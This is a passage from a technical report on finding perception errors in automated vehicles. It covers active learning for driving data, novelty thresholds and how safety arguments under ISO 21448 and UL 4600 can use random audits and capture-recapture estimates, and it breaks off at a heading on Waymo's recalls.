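The comparison needs a tolerance, such as the one Xu and colleagues use to decide whether a planned path matches one that people have rated. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the path may differ by up to 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, and by up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five seconds. At lower speeds the tolerances shrink, to as little as half these values. They were not designed for sorting perception errors, so an operator would have to check that they suit its own planner.

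Even with an exact replay, the filter can discard an important error. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian, but the car ahead brakes for them. The planner slows down for that car, so the planned path is the same with or without the pedestrian, and the filter drops the scene. The same perception error could be dangerous when there is no car ahead.

The replay also requires knowing the correct objects, which nobody has labelled in a new recording. Xu and colleagues mention that measures based on labelled positions become impractical for a flock of birds. Distance filters have a similar weakness when they run on the car, because they take each object's position from the perception system whose output is in doubt. If that system misses an object, the filter has no position to use. The task-aware monitor described earlier avoids part of this problem by comparing the reported scene with plausible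 corrections of it.

A language model can help to decide whether a broken rule matters. In the method of Sun and colleagues, the model looks at the camera images and a map view of the scene, and chooses which driving rules apply. Ordinary code then calculates a score for each rule, and the final score is

S = Σ g·w·s / Σ g·w

where s is a rule's score from 0 to 1, w its weight, and g the model's judgement of whether the rule applies. Suppose a car crosses the lane line to pass a parked van. It scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 for both safety distance and progress. With equal weights and all three rules switched on, its score is 0.67. If the model switches lane keeping off, the score is 1 and the flag disappears.

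On 1,083 test windows, of which 23.3% were real failures, the rules alone found the failures with an average precision of 26.3%, barely better than a random ranking. Letting the language model choose the rules raised this to 59.0%. Asking GPT-5.4 for a judgement directly gave 23.7%, so the gain evidently did not come from simply adding a language model. The comparison puts the plain rules at a disadvantage, because the researchers had selected the windows for their low rule scores. The method could also switch off the wrong rule, for example giving a perfect score to a car that drifts over the line because it misread the markings.

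### Setting the threshold by the error that matters

Task-aware novelty detection keeps an ordinary novelty score but changes what its threshold means. As described earlier, Sinha and colleagues calibrate such a score against the errors that an aircraft's controller can tolerate. They treat an estimate as reliable if its error e satisfies

‖A·e‖∞ ≤ α

which means that the largest weighted error must stay within a limit α. The matrix A sets the weights. Suppose an aircraft's controller can tolerate an error of 2 metres sideways and 5 degrees in heading. With weights of 1/2 and 1/5 and a limit of 1, an error of 1 metre and 4 degrees gives 0.5 and 0.8, so the estimate is reliable. An error of 1 metre and 6 degrees gives 0.5 and 1.2, which counts as a fault.

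After calibration, rain is no longer a reason to raise the alarm if the errors stay within the limit, however unusual the images look. But calibration does not improve the score itself, so a score only loosely related to the error still flags many harmless scenes.

A wider limit requires the controller to leave more room for error during normal operation, but a narrower one sets off the alarm more often. An operator that uses the limit to choose recordings would also discard every error just inside it, even though a new planner that drives closer to obstacles might not tolerate those errors.

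It is hard to measure how many hazardous scenes any of these filters discards. If a filter keeps 6% of the harmless flags and 90% of the hazardous ones from the first example, reviewers see about 3,000 flags instead of 50,000, but only 8.6 of them, or 0.28%, are hazardous. The 47,000 discarded flags contain about one hazardous scene, which a random sample of 1,000 would include about once in 50 attempts. Sampling therefore can't show whether the filter loses 10% of the hazards or half of them. To find out, the operator has to run the filter on scenes already known to be hazardous, as Li and colleagues did with their confirmed scenes.

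### Reasons to keep harmless novelty

A harmless scene can be the beginning of a hazardous one. The detector that Taha and colleagues trained most often erred by labeling an object harmful one or two frames too early. In one example, a box counted as harmless in one frame and as harmful in the next, 0.3 seconds later. A filter applied to single frames would reject the first and keep the second. If the threshold or upload quota excluded the second frame, the operator would lose the event, so it makes more sense to filter whole clips.

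A detector usually has the same weakness wherever the object lies. If it ignores a mattress on the hard shoulder, it will probably ignore one in the lane. In the simulation by Taha and colleagues, unfamiliar objects appeared outside the danger zone about 16 times as often as inside it. If real roads had a similar ratio, an operator that kept the harmless cases would have about 16 chances to discover the weakness for each hazardous encounter. In ISO 21448 terms, the harmless scene already involves the weakness and much of the triggering condition, and differs from the hazardous one only in the object's position.

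Harmless scenes may also broaden the training data. Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on three driving datasets and found that those trained on BDD100K, which has the most labelled classes of the three, did best on unusual objects. RetinaNet, for example, had an average recall of 12.8% when trained on BDD100K, 11.9% on SODA10M and 8.4% on Waymo's data. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the number of classes is only one plausible explanation.

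Rejected candidates can be useful because the software wrongly flagged them. *DriveDNA* includes its 14,152 rejected lane changes as labelled examples for training better detectors. The reasonable manoeuvres in Sun and colleagues' data similarly taught the language model when a rule does not apply.

Measuring a search properly also requires harmless scenes. For *SearchAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding rare objects in driving images, people inspected every image, including those that an automatic search might have dismissed. Researchers can therefore count both the objects a method misses and the images it returns by mistake. The work took eight months. Annotators spent more than a minute per image on average, and each image had at least two reviews.

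At one minute per image, a single pass through the 50,000 flags in the first example would take over 800 hours, so fully reviewing every flag is rarely realistic. Harmless scenes are of two kinds. In some, perception was right, and a modest sample of these is enough for measuring and training. In others, perception was wrong but caused no harm. These are rarer, and an operator has good reason to keep all of them.

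## Does choosing driving data by uncertainty improve the next model?

Labelling a flagged scene is worthwhile if it improves the next model more than labelling a random scene would. In active learning, the current model's outputs determine which data people label next. On driving data, its results range from large gains over random selection to clear losses. Much of the difference depends on whether a method selects objects that were rare in the model's training data or objects that nobody could see well.

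### The active learning loop

1. Engineers train a model on the data that already have labels.
2. The model runs over unlabelled recordings, and software gives every frame or object a score.
3. Software selects frames or objects by their scores until it reaches the labelling budget.
4. People label the selection.
5. Engineers retrain the model on the enlarged dataset, test it on separate labelled data, and return to step 2.

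The control is a model trained the same way on an equally large random selection from the same pool. Most studies simulate step 4 by hiding the labels of an existing dataset and revealing them only for the images a method selects.

This simulation makes random selection look better than it would on a fleet's recordings. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, point out that research datasets consist of images already chosen for labelling, so most are informative. Raw recordings contain far more irrelevant footage.

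The study by Haussmann and colleagues at NVIDIA is still one of the largest tests on driving images. They had 847,000 training images labelled for cars, pedestrians, bicycles, traffic signs and traffic lights. They trained an ensemble of six detectors on 100,000 of these images, chosen at random, and treated the rest as unlabelled. They then added 200,000 images per round. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, averaged over several object sizes.

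### From object scores to a batch of frames

NVIDIA's detector outputs a map for each class, with a probability for every patch of the image. The software computes the mutual information between the six ensemble members at each position, so places without a detected box also get a score. A pedestrian the detector didn't box can therefore raise the image's score if some members output 0.4 and others 0.1, but not if all six output 0.02.

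The software then reduces the maps to one number per image by taking the maximum or the average. In the results after one round, this choice affects both the labelling cost and the accuracy.

| Selection | Accuracy (%) | Boxes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.36 | 3.70 |
| Mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout | 71.98 | 3.10 |
| Mutual information from the ensemble, maximum | 75.30 | 4.77 |
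| Mutual information from the ensemble, average | 74.86 | 6.03 |
| Entropy of the final boxes, summed | 75.71 | 7.11 |

Summing the entropy of the boxes gave the highest accuracy, but it favoured crowded images and produced almost twice as many boxes as random selection. The maximum rule, which Haussmann and colleagues consider the best trade-off, produced 29% more boxes than random selection, so part of its two-point gain may come from the extra boxes. Monte Carlo dropout did worse than random selection, though it also selected images with fewer objects.

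As with upload quotas, the highest scores tend to come from runs of near-identical frames. A common remedy is the core-set method, which picks images far apart in feature space. Haussmann and colleagues weight the distance by uncertainty, so each step selects the image with the largest value of

s(x) · min d(x, c)

where s is the uncertainty score and the minimum runs over the distances to all images c selected so far. Suppose the software has just picked a frame with a score of 0.90. The next frame of the same video scores 0.88 and lies at a distance of 0.05, which gives 0.044. A frame from another street scores only 0.60 but lies at a distance of 0.80, which gives 0.48, so it is the next choice.

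In a test with 10,000 selected images, accuracy was 69.7% with random selection, 70.4% with the most uncertain images and 71.3% with the best diversity method. Some combinations of method, features and distance measure did slightly worse than uncertainty alone. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* describes a simpler two-step approach from earlier research, which takes the most uncertain samples and then removes redundant ones by diversity sampling.

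### A lead that shrinks as the pool empties

Haussmann and colleagues also ran three consecutive rounds, choosing the most uncertain images each time. In one version, the software could choose images that were already labeled, which then appeared more than once in the training set. The scores in this table can be compared with each other but not with those from the single round above.

| Training images | Random | Uncertainty | Uncertainty with repeats | Distinct images with repeats |
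|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 277,000 |
| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 355,000 |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 402,000 |

Without repeats, the lead over random selection fell from 3.2 points to 0.3 because the pool was running out. A selection of 700,000 images is 83% of those available, so any two selections of that size must share most of their images. A fleet's pool never runs out in this way, so the early rounds are the better guide for an operator.

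The model trained on all the data reached only 69.0%, less than the one trained on 300,000 uncertain images. With repeated images, accuracy on bicycles reached 65.3% in the third round, against 55.6% for the full dataset, while accuracy on cars was slightly lower (91.9% against 92.3%). Showing the detector its difficult images more often probably worked partly by giving more weight to bicycles, and it requires no new labels. *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning* (Chitta, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) had already suggested that some samples in large datasets may contribute nothing to training or even harm it.

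### Against human experts, on two test sets

The second part of NVIDIA's study is closer to a fleet's situation. The aim was to improve the detection of people and bicycles at night, and the pool held two million unlabelled night images from cars on the road. An ensemble of eight detectors scored the images, and the software selected the 19,000 with the highest scores, alternating between the two classes. Human experts separately picked 19,000 images they expected to help. The labelling times for the two sets were within 5% of each other.

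Haussmann and colleagues kept 10% of each set for testing and repeated the split three times. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the detector trained without the new data.

| Test images | New training images chosen by | Person | Bicycle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test sets | Experts | +0.74 | +1.36 | +0.62 |
| Both test sets | Ensemble | +3.28 | +5.94 | +1.07 |
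| Experts' test set only | Experts | +1.28 | +2.28 | +0.58 |
| Experts' test set only | Ensemble | +1.35 | +3.18 | +0.28 |

The paper's headline result, a gain for bicycles more than four times the experts', comes from the combined test set. Half of that set consists of images the ensemble picked, which resemble its own training images. On the experts' test images, the ensemble's data gave 1.4 times the experts' gain for bicycles and almost the same gain for people. That is still a good result, because this test favoured the experts and selecting images with software took none of their time. The experiment had no randomly selected training set, so it doesn't show how much of either gain would have come from any 19,000 labelled night images.

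On the original test set of 33,000 images, the retrained models performed about as well as the old one. An operator looking only at that set would have concluded that the labelling had not helped.

### Rare vehicles in Waymo's lidar data

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) ran the most informative experiment on which uncertain objects to label, in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. They argue that a detector is uncertain about an object either because it is rare, like a truck with an unusual shape, or because it is hard, like a car with only a few lidar points on it. They expect more labels to help only with the rare objects. This is the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty described earlier.

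One of the paper's two methods for finding rare objects trains five detectors that differ only in their random initialization. For each object, it computes the variance of the five detection scores, counting a miss as 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, for example, have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.14. A filter then sets the variance to zero unless the object has more than 200 lidar points and is less than 50 metres away.

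The other method uses a normalizing flow, the density model described earlier. The software takes the features inside each predicted box from the detector's bird's-eye-view map and reduces them to ten numbers. It then trains the flow on these numbers from all the boxes. An object with a low density counts as rare. A combined version also applies the distance and point filter to the flow's choices.

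The experiment started with 10% of the training recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset, fully labelled, and hid the labels of the rest. Each method could select 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining. The software sent the highest-scoring object to a person, who labelled its whole track, then discarded every detection that overlapped that track before moving to the next object. Selecting by track rather than by frame avoids choosing the same truck separately in 200 frames, and it suits labelling tools, which handle whole tracks more efficiently.

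Jiang and colleagues used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a check because such vehicles are known to be rare. The table gives their share of the selected tracks, where reported, and the detector's average precision after retraining, in percent. In every row except the last, the detector labelled the objects that people had not.

| How the tracks were chosen | Share of large vehicles | Precision, all vehicles | Precision, large vehicles |
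|---|---|---|---|
| No new tracks | – | 85.4 | 35.0 |
| At random | 2.60 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Ensemble variance | 13.72 | 86.9 | 35.3 |
| Ensemble variance with filter | 24.61 | 88.6 | 47.8 |
| Flow | 30.60 | 88.2 | 48.3 |
| Largest predicted boxes | – | 86.5 | 49.8 |
| Known errors | – | 86.5 | 34.1 |
| True large vehicles | 100 | 86.9 | 58.3 |
| All tracks labelled by people | – | 89.5 | 60.2 |

Ensemble variance alone found about 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 for random selection, but the retrained detector was no better at detecting large vehicles. Many of the selected objects, including some of the large vehicles, were probably far away or mostly hidden. A filter with only two thresholds raised precision on large vehicles by 12.5 points.

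The "known errors" row is the most awkward result for anyone who wants a signal that finds perception errors. This method used the hidden labels to rank tracks by the detector's actual errors, which uncertainty scores can only estimate. It did worse than random selection for large vehicles and for vehicles overall. Jiang and colleagues explain that selecting by error favours difficult examples that don't help the model improve. An error that makes a poor training example can still be worth finding for a test or a change to the system.

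The combined version selected the largest share of large vehicles, 31.86%. Its accuracy was measured only with better automatic labels for the remaining objects, which came from a stronger detector that works offline on whole sequences of lidar scans. Those labels improved overall precision more than any selection method did. With no new human labels, they raised precision on all vehicles to 90.2%, above the detector trained entirely on human labels, but precision on large vehicles reached only 41.9%. Adding the combined selection raised precision to 57.1% on large vehicles and 90.4% on all vehicles. The paper's abstract reports a 30.97% gain on rare objects, which is a relative figure and matches a baseline of 43.59% that appears elsewhere in the paper. With twice the budget, precision on large vehicles reached 61.2%, about the same as with all human labels.

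An operator with a good automatic labelling system therefore gains little from having people label ordinary cars. Human labels still add something for unusual vehicles, where the automatic labels are weakest.

### Ambiguous objects that use up the budget

The problem is worse in camera-only 3D detection, because a single camera cannot measure distance. *IDEAL-M3D* (Meier, Günther and colleagues, 2025) selects single objects for labelling instead of whole images. The table shows average precision in percent, averaged over the growing labelling budget. The KITTI figures are for cars, and the Waymo figures are for all vehicles and use a looser overlap requirement.

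| Selection | KITTI, whole images | KITTI, single objects | Waymo, whole images | Waymo, single objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.97 | 13.53 | 8.07 | 8.19 |
| Lowest confidence | 14.20 | 8.93 | 8.03 | 8.06 |
| Ensemble disagreement about distance | 13.00 | 9.07 | 7.68 | 8.79 |
| Core-set | 13.50 | 13.82 | 8.10 | 8.84 |
| IDEAL-M3D | 14.83 | 16.18 | – | 9.02 |

On KITTI, choosing single objects to label by low confidence worked far worse than choosing them at random, because the method mostly picked distant objects. Choosing whole images by the same score worked better than random selection, but labellers then also marked the nearby cars in each image, which apparently hid the score's weakness.

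On Waymo's data, ensemble disagreement did beat random selection of single objects. Meier and colleagues suggest that the data explain the difference. The Waymo images are video frames 300 milliseconds apart, so labelling every object in a frame repeats much of what the previous frame showed. The benefit of selecting by uncertainty can therefore depend on how repetitive the recordings are, and a fleet's recordings are very repetitive.

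The paper's own method ignores uncertainty and uses an ensemble only to measure how different two objects are. The ensemble's three detectors have different backbones, so each represents an object differently. With 60% of KITTI's labels, the method reached an average precision of 18.87% on the official test, compared with 19.15% for the same detector trained on all the labels. The paper lists extremely rare classes as a weakness of the method.

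Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, tested the effect of ambiguity more directly. They sorted images from roadside cameras by how hard a person found them to interpret from one view, then trained one detector on the clear images and another on the ambiguous ones, with the same number of labels and the same mix of classes. The detector trained on ambiguous images was worse on cars and pedestrians and about the same on cyclists. Poor labels are unlikely to explain the gap, because both detectors used the dataset's original labels, which annotators had checked against other views or sensors. The results apply only partly to vehicles because the cameras were at the roadside, but a fleet that sends ambiguous images to labellers without a second view may do worse still.

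In the same study, choosing data by entropy, the usual uncertainty score, gave better results than random selection with one detector and worse results with another. With BEVHeight, average precision over three classes was 36.0% for entropy and 34.4% for random selection. With BEVSpread, it was 32.4% for entropy and 33.7% for random selection.

Mao and colleagues instead start by keeping images in which the detector is *confident* about distance. From these they choose a balanced mix of classes, then look for unusual arrangements of objects. This gave 38.3% with BEVHeight and 35.7% with BEVSpread. When they looked for unusual arrangements first, BEVHeight's result on the hardest test objects fell from 38.5% to 28.6%, below the 34.7% for random selection.

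### When the first model is weak

Every score in the loop comes from a model trained on the labels available so far, which are few early on. Meier and colleagues found early distance estimates so unreliable that they could not use them to tell a labeller which object to mark. Instead, they show the labeller the object's position in the image.

A weak detector's features can also lead to poor data selection. When Meier and colleagues compared objects by one detector's features, the average result on KITTI was 13.82%. It rose to 15.09% when they added features from a pretrained image network that had not been trained on the detector's labels. The image network needed no further training, so total training time increased by only about 1%.

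Labelling single objects also leaves gaps in the training data. If a person labels one cyclist in an image but not the three others, ordinary training teaches the detector that those three are background. Meier and colleagues therefore exclude from the classification loss any region where an earlier prediction is still unlabelled. Waymo's team filled such gaps with automatic labels. Neither method covers objects the detector never predicted, and the next model may become more confident in ignoring them.

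### Models that output a path

Choosing data serves a different purpose for end-to-end driving models, which go from sensor data to a planned path. Every recording includes the driver's actual path for free. Object and map labels still cost money if the model needs them, but for very large datasets, computing time for training also becomes a limit.

In *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), who are unconnected with the Waymo study, divide the unlabelled clips by light, weather, acceleration and turning, all of which the car already records. They draw the first training set from all the groups instead of choosing it at random. In later rounds, they choose clips in which the model's internal features for road users and the map change most from frame to frame. Within each clip, they label only the longest run of frames with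 another road user close by. Trained on 30% of the nuScenes training data, the planner performed nearly as well as when trained on all of it.

They measured performance by comparing the planned path with the human driver's path and counting collisions in recorded scenes. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite research showing that such measures correlate poorly with driving quality when the model's own actions affect what happens next. They use a composite score for following rules such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane.

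Dimlioglu and colleagues don't select clips by uncertainty. They split the pool into groups, by city for example, and run small trial trainings to estimate how much the driving score rises when they add n clips from group i:

ΔU_i(n) = a_i · (1 − exp(−n / τ_i))

Here a_i is the most that group i can contribute, and τ_i controls how quickly the gain from each added clip shrinks. The software adds clips one at a time, each from the group with the largest expected gain. Suppose motorway clips have a = 2 and τ = 200, and city clips have a = 4 and τ = 1,000. The first motorway clip adds about 0.010 points and the first city clip about 0.004. The software takes motorway clips until their gain has also fallen to 0.004, after about 183 clips, and then takes clips from both groups.

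The method matched the score of the full dataset with 42% fewer clips, and it beat alternatives including random selection, a core-set, and selection by the entropy of the planner's scores for possible paths with up to 80% less data. The formula assumes that the groups' gains add up, although the planner may learn the same thing from clips from two cities. Within each group, the rule as printed first selects the clips on which the planner already scores highest. This may or may not help the average score, but it is unlikely to find the planner's worst failures.

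### Searching by language and image embeddings

An operator who already has one example of a failure can search for similar scenes. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a driving-simulation challenge, describes how a team chose 1,400 training clips this way, using three methods. The team used labels for the car's movement and the objects around it, first to find under-represented manoeuvres, such as lane changes, and later to find clips resembling the model's failures. It also used a vision-language model to write descriptions and tags for the scenes, then searched these for contexts like those of the failures. Finally, it compared scene embeddings to find clips far from the existing training data and clips close to known failures.

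Searching for scenes similar to a known failure can collect hundreds of examples of one weakness, but it requires a first example. Searching for scenes far from the training data doesn't require a known failure, but it also returns scenes that the model handles well.

When software chooses scenes using descriptions in words, a reviewer can read why it chose each one. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) describes a method that looks for outliers among the objects and also selects scenes that contain named rare objects. AlShami and colleagues mention that Greer and Trivedi (2024) used language embeddings to find novel driving scenes and asked people to label them.

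These searches can miss small objects, as can any score for a whole image. In the images used by *MINER* (2026), a study of searching for rare objects, the typical rare object covers 0.65% of the image. *MINER* reports that a single embedding of the whole image represents such small objects least well. A pedestrian 40 metres away covers a much smaller share of a driving image. Embedding each object separately, as Meier and colleagues do, solves this for objects that the detector has found. Finding the others would require embedding many overlapping parts of every image.

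### A higher average or a new kind of failure

An operator may label flagged scenes to raise the model's average score or to find unknown types of failure. The same selection rule is rarely best for both goals.

Rare failures hardly affect an average. If a detector misses every overturned trailer, and one labelled object in 10,000 is an overturned trailer, then fixing the fault raises recall by 0.01 percentage points. Two training runs of the same network can easily differ by more than that. If the test set contains no overturned trailers, the measured gain is zero. Even when the figure for Waymo's large vehicles, nearly 4% of all vehicles, improved by 15 points, the overall figure barely changed.

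Selection rules that raise average performance also tend to discard the data needed to find unknown failures. Waymo's filter removes every object beyond 50 metres, so it can't reveal a detector failure on a particular kind of vehicle at 80 metres. Mao and colleagues' first step removes scenes in which the detector can't estimate distance. A method that estimates the benefit of each group of clips needs enough clips per group for trial trainings, but an unknown failure type may have only one.

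Selecting true large vehicles gave the best result on large vehicles of any 3% selection that used the detector's own labels, but it was slightly worse than random selection on vehicles overall. Choosing the largest predicted boxes beat both of Waymo's more complex methods on large vehicles when all three used those labels. If engineers already know which objects cause trouble, a simple rule may be enough. The flow's advantage is that it didn't need large vehicles to be specified in advance. The rarest objects it found also included a motorcycle underneath a trailer, a truck's loading ramp, and several boxes that labellers had drawn wrongly.

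Discovery also needs less labelling than improving the model. One clip and a reviewer's note may be enough, with no bounding boxes, and an ambiguous scene that would be useless for training can still reveal a new triggering condition. Improving the model on that condition then takes many clear examples, which a similarity search can supply. An operator can therefore divide its labels between the two goals, much as the selection algorithm for model assertions spreads a quarter of its labels evenly over all its checks, including those that no longer bring gains.

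Testing whether a signal finds unknown failures requires a pool that engineers know contains novel scenes. For example, they could remove every scene with a horse-drawn carriage from the first training set, put a few such scenes into the unlabelled pool, and count how many clips reviewers must watch before the first carriage appears. Comparing that count with the one for random selection would show whether the signal helps, even if the retrained model's average score doesn't change.

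## What can a safety argument claim on the strength of these signals?

Before releasing an automated vehicle, a company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety argument makes a claim about the vehicle, gives evidence for it, and explains how the evidence supports it. An operator can easily support the claim that its signals exposed eight new triggering conditions last year, because it has the clips that show them. The claim that few hazardous errors remain is much harder to support, because it concerns scenes that no signal flagged and nobody watched.

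### Duties under the standards

ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios. In the 2022 edition, they set acceptance criteria for the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safety measures (clause 6.5). They then plan how to test against those criteria (clause 9), produce validation results, and evaluate the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (clause 11). Finally, they use the accumulated evidence to make a recommendation on release (clause 12).

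Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, covers what to observe in the field after release and how to evaluate and resolve the safety issues that come up. ISO's example is field monitoring of incidents. Uncertainty and novelty scores could point to a weakness before an incident occurs, but running a trigger doesn't fulfil the duty by itself, since somebody still has to evaluate and resolve what it finds.

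A revision of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. ISO's French project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists a second edition at stage 20.00, meaning the committee has registered it as a new project. *Road vehicles*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives 14 October 2025 as the starting date. The project's scope still matches the 2022 text. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has the status "Current, Under Review", so developers still work to the 2022 clauses.

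ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for trained models, covering undesired vehicle behaviour caused by errors in AI elements or insufficiencies in their outputs. UL, a testing and certification company, explains that the document extends the concepts of ISO 21448 with a causal model for tracing an insufficiency to its root cause. In UL's example, a training dataset lacks a type of animal because its specification was incomplete, and a vehicle then meets that animal on the road. A novelty detector might flag the animal. But if engineers only add pictures of it to the training set, the specification stays incomplete, and other animals may still be missing.

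ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI outside the vehicle that can indirectly affect the vehicle's safety, such as AI used for field monitoring (ISO, 2024). A novelty detector that runs at the depot may therefore need a safety justification too. ISO's table of contents for an August 2024 draft lists a section on metrics, measurements and threshold design.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case, a written argument whose claims the developer supports with evidence and keeps up to date. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which attach a measurement and a threshold to a claim. A measurement beyond the threshold shows that the claim no longer holds. The number of flags per 1,000 kilometres would be a poor indicator, although it is an obvious candidate.

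### Why few flags are not evidence of few failures

The number of real errors a signal flags equals the total number of errors multiplied by the signal's recall, and an operator usually knows neither factor. Suppose one fleet has 1,000 hazardous errors in a month and a signal that catches 5% of them, while another has 60 errors and a signal that catches 80%. Reviewers confirm 50 errors in the first fleet and 48 in the second, although the signals missed 950 and 12 respectively.

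Comparing the same fleet before and after an update avoids some of this difficulty but adds another, because retraining on flagged scenes mainly fixes errors that the signal can detect. Suppose a detector makes 100 hazardous errors a month, of which 50 raise the uncertainty score and 50 are made with high confidence. After retraining, the uncertain errors fall to 10 and the confident ones stay at 50. Confirmed errors among the flags have dropped by 80%, but total hazardous errors have dropped by only 40%. The signal's recall has also fallen from 50% to 17%, so the next month's flags are even less informative about the total.

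An operator could estimate the total number of errors by measuring recall on labelled drives and dividing the number of confirmed errors by it. With 10 confirmed errors, a recall of 80% implies a total of about 12, and a recall of 10% implies 100. But clause 11 concerns errors that the operator doesn't yet know how to look for, and labelled drives don't contain those.

### Auditing the scenes that no signal flagged

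A random audit avoids the signal's blind spots by ignoring its scores. Reviewers take a random sample of unflagged scenes and check each for a hazardous error. If a fraction p of all unflagged scenes contains one, the chance that n sampled scenes contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of finding no errors in n scenes falls to 5%. For large n it is very close to 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An audit of 3,000 scenes that finds no errors therefore gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, such a result would occur less than 5% of the time. Reaching a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 scenes without an error.

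Finding an error doesn't ruin the audit, but it raises the bound.

| Hazardous errors found | Upper bound from 3,000 scenes | Upper bound from 300,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 29,000 |

This result could serve as an indicator in the sense of UL 4600. An audit of 3,000 unflagged scenes would support the claim that fewer than 1 in 500 such scenes contain a hazardous error if it found at most one error, but not if it found two. The operator has to fix the sample size in advance and report every audit. Otherwise it could repeat the audit until one found no errors, which would happen about once in 20 attempts even if 1 in 1,000 unflagged scenes contained a hazardous error.

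At 20 seconds per scene, the small audit takes 17 hours of reviewing and the large one about 1,700. Collecting the clips can take longer. The fleet in the earlier example, with 1,000 cars that each upload one random clip a day, would need three days to collect 3,000 clips and 300 days to collect 300,000. The perception software would probably change several times in 300 days, and the bound applies only to the version that produced the outputs. Engineers can run a new version over the old clips if people have labelled what was really there and nobody has used the clips for training.

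Several other conditions can weaken the bound.

- **Reviewers miss things.** If they notice only 80% of hazardous errors, a clean audit of 3,000 scenes gives a bound of 1 in 800.
- **Scenes from one drive resemble each other.** If 3,000 scenes come from 100 drives and all the scenes in a drive are alike, the audit has only 100 independent samples, and the bound is about 3 in 100.
- **The average hides rare conditions.** If 1% of the scenes show roadworks, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate at roadworks is below about 10%.

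We can partly solve the last problem by sampling roadworks, night drives or heavy rain more often than their share and weighting the results to correct for this. This only works for conditions that somebody has thought to treat separately.

Even a good bound on the error rate can leave the signal's recall very uncertain. In the earlier example with one million scenes, the signal raised about 50,000 flags and caught nine or ten hazardous errors. If an audit of 3,000 of the 950,000 unflagged scenes found no hazardous errors, that result would still be compatible with almost 950 missed errors, which would put recall at about 1%. If an audit of 300,000 found none, there could still be seven missed errors, so a signal that caught nine might have caught only nine of 16.

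The acceptable rate also depends on the size of the fleet. As in the earlier example, a rate of one hazardous error in 100,000 scenes means three or four such errors a day for 1,000 cars. To turn this bound into a claim about injuries, the safety argument needs separate evidence on how often a hazardous error ends in a crash.

### Estimating unseen error types from two signals

An audit estimates how often errors occur. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, uses two signals to search the same recordings and estimates how many *types* of error remain undiscovered.

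Suppose a novelty score has led reviewers to 60 types of error and a flicker check to 50, with 30 types in both lists. The flicker check found 30 of the 60 types on the novelty list, so its recall is apparently 50%. If it found 50 types at a recall of 50%, there must be 100 types in total:

N = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the signals found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different types, which leaves an estimated 20 unseen. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. With lists of this size, an approximate 95% interval for the total is 84 to 115 types, which corresponds to between 4 and 35 unseen.

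The calculation assumes that the two signals find types independently. Signals based on the same network often share blind spots, which breaks this assumption. If there were 40 more types that neither signal could detect, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but 60 types would be unseen instead of 20.

The estimate can fail even when both signals find some of the types that are hard to find. Suppose there are 200 types, 100 easy to find and 100 hard. Each signal finds 60% of the easy types and 10% of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each list then has about 70 types and the overlap is about 37, which gives an estimate of 132 types in total. Together the signals have found about 103, so the operator expects 29 more, but 97 have yet to be found.

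The formula gives too high an estimate when the signals tend to find different failures. A novelty score tends to find strange objects, and a flicker check finds familiar ones that the detector barely picks up. If the two shared only 10 types, the formula would give 300. Reviewers can also inflate the estimate by filing the same failure under two names. Doing this for five of the 30 shared types would reduce the overlap to 25 and raise the estimate to 120.

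An operator can use the random audit as a check because it selects scenes without using any score. Suppose the audit finds 20 types of error, 12 of which the two signals had already found. The signals' combined coverage is then about 60%, not the 80% estimated from their overlap, and the estimated total rises from 100 types to 133. Even 133 is probably too low, because a random sample mostly finds common types, which the signals have had more chances to detect.

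The estimate leaves out types that never occurred in the recordings, and it counts a harmless type the same as a deadly one. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, adds complete ignorance to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and argues that nobody can ever fully disregard it on open roads, because the environment changes and new phenomena appear. His case study on detecting vehicles with lidar began with causes of missed vehicles that experts could name, such as occlusion, reflections and weather. A statistical search of the data then added traffic density. Such a search can turn an unknown triggering condition into a known one, but the length of the resulting list doesn't indicate how many conditions remain unknown.

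### Waymo's recalls in 2026

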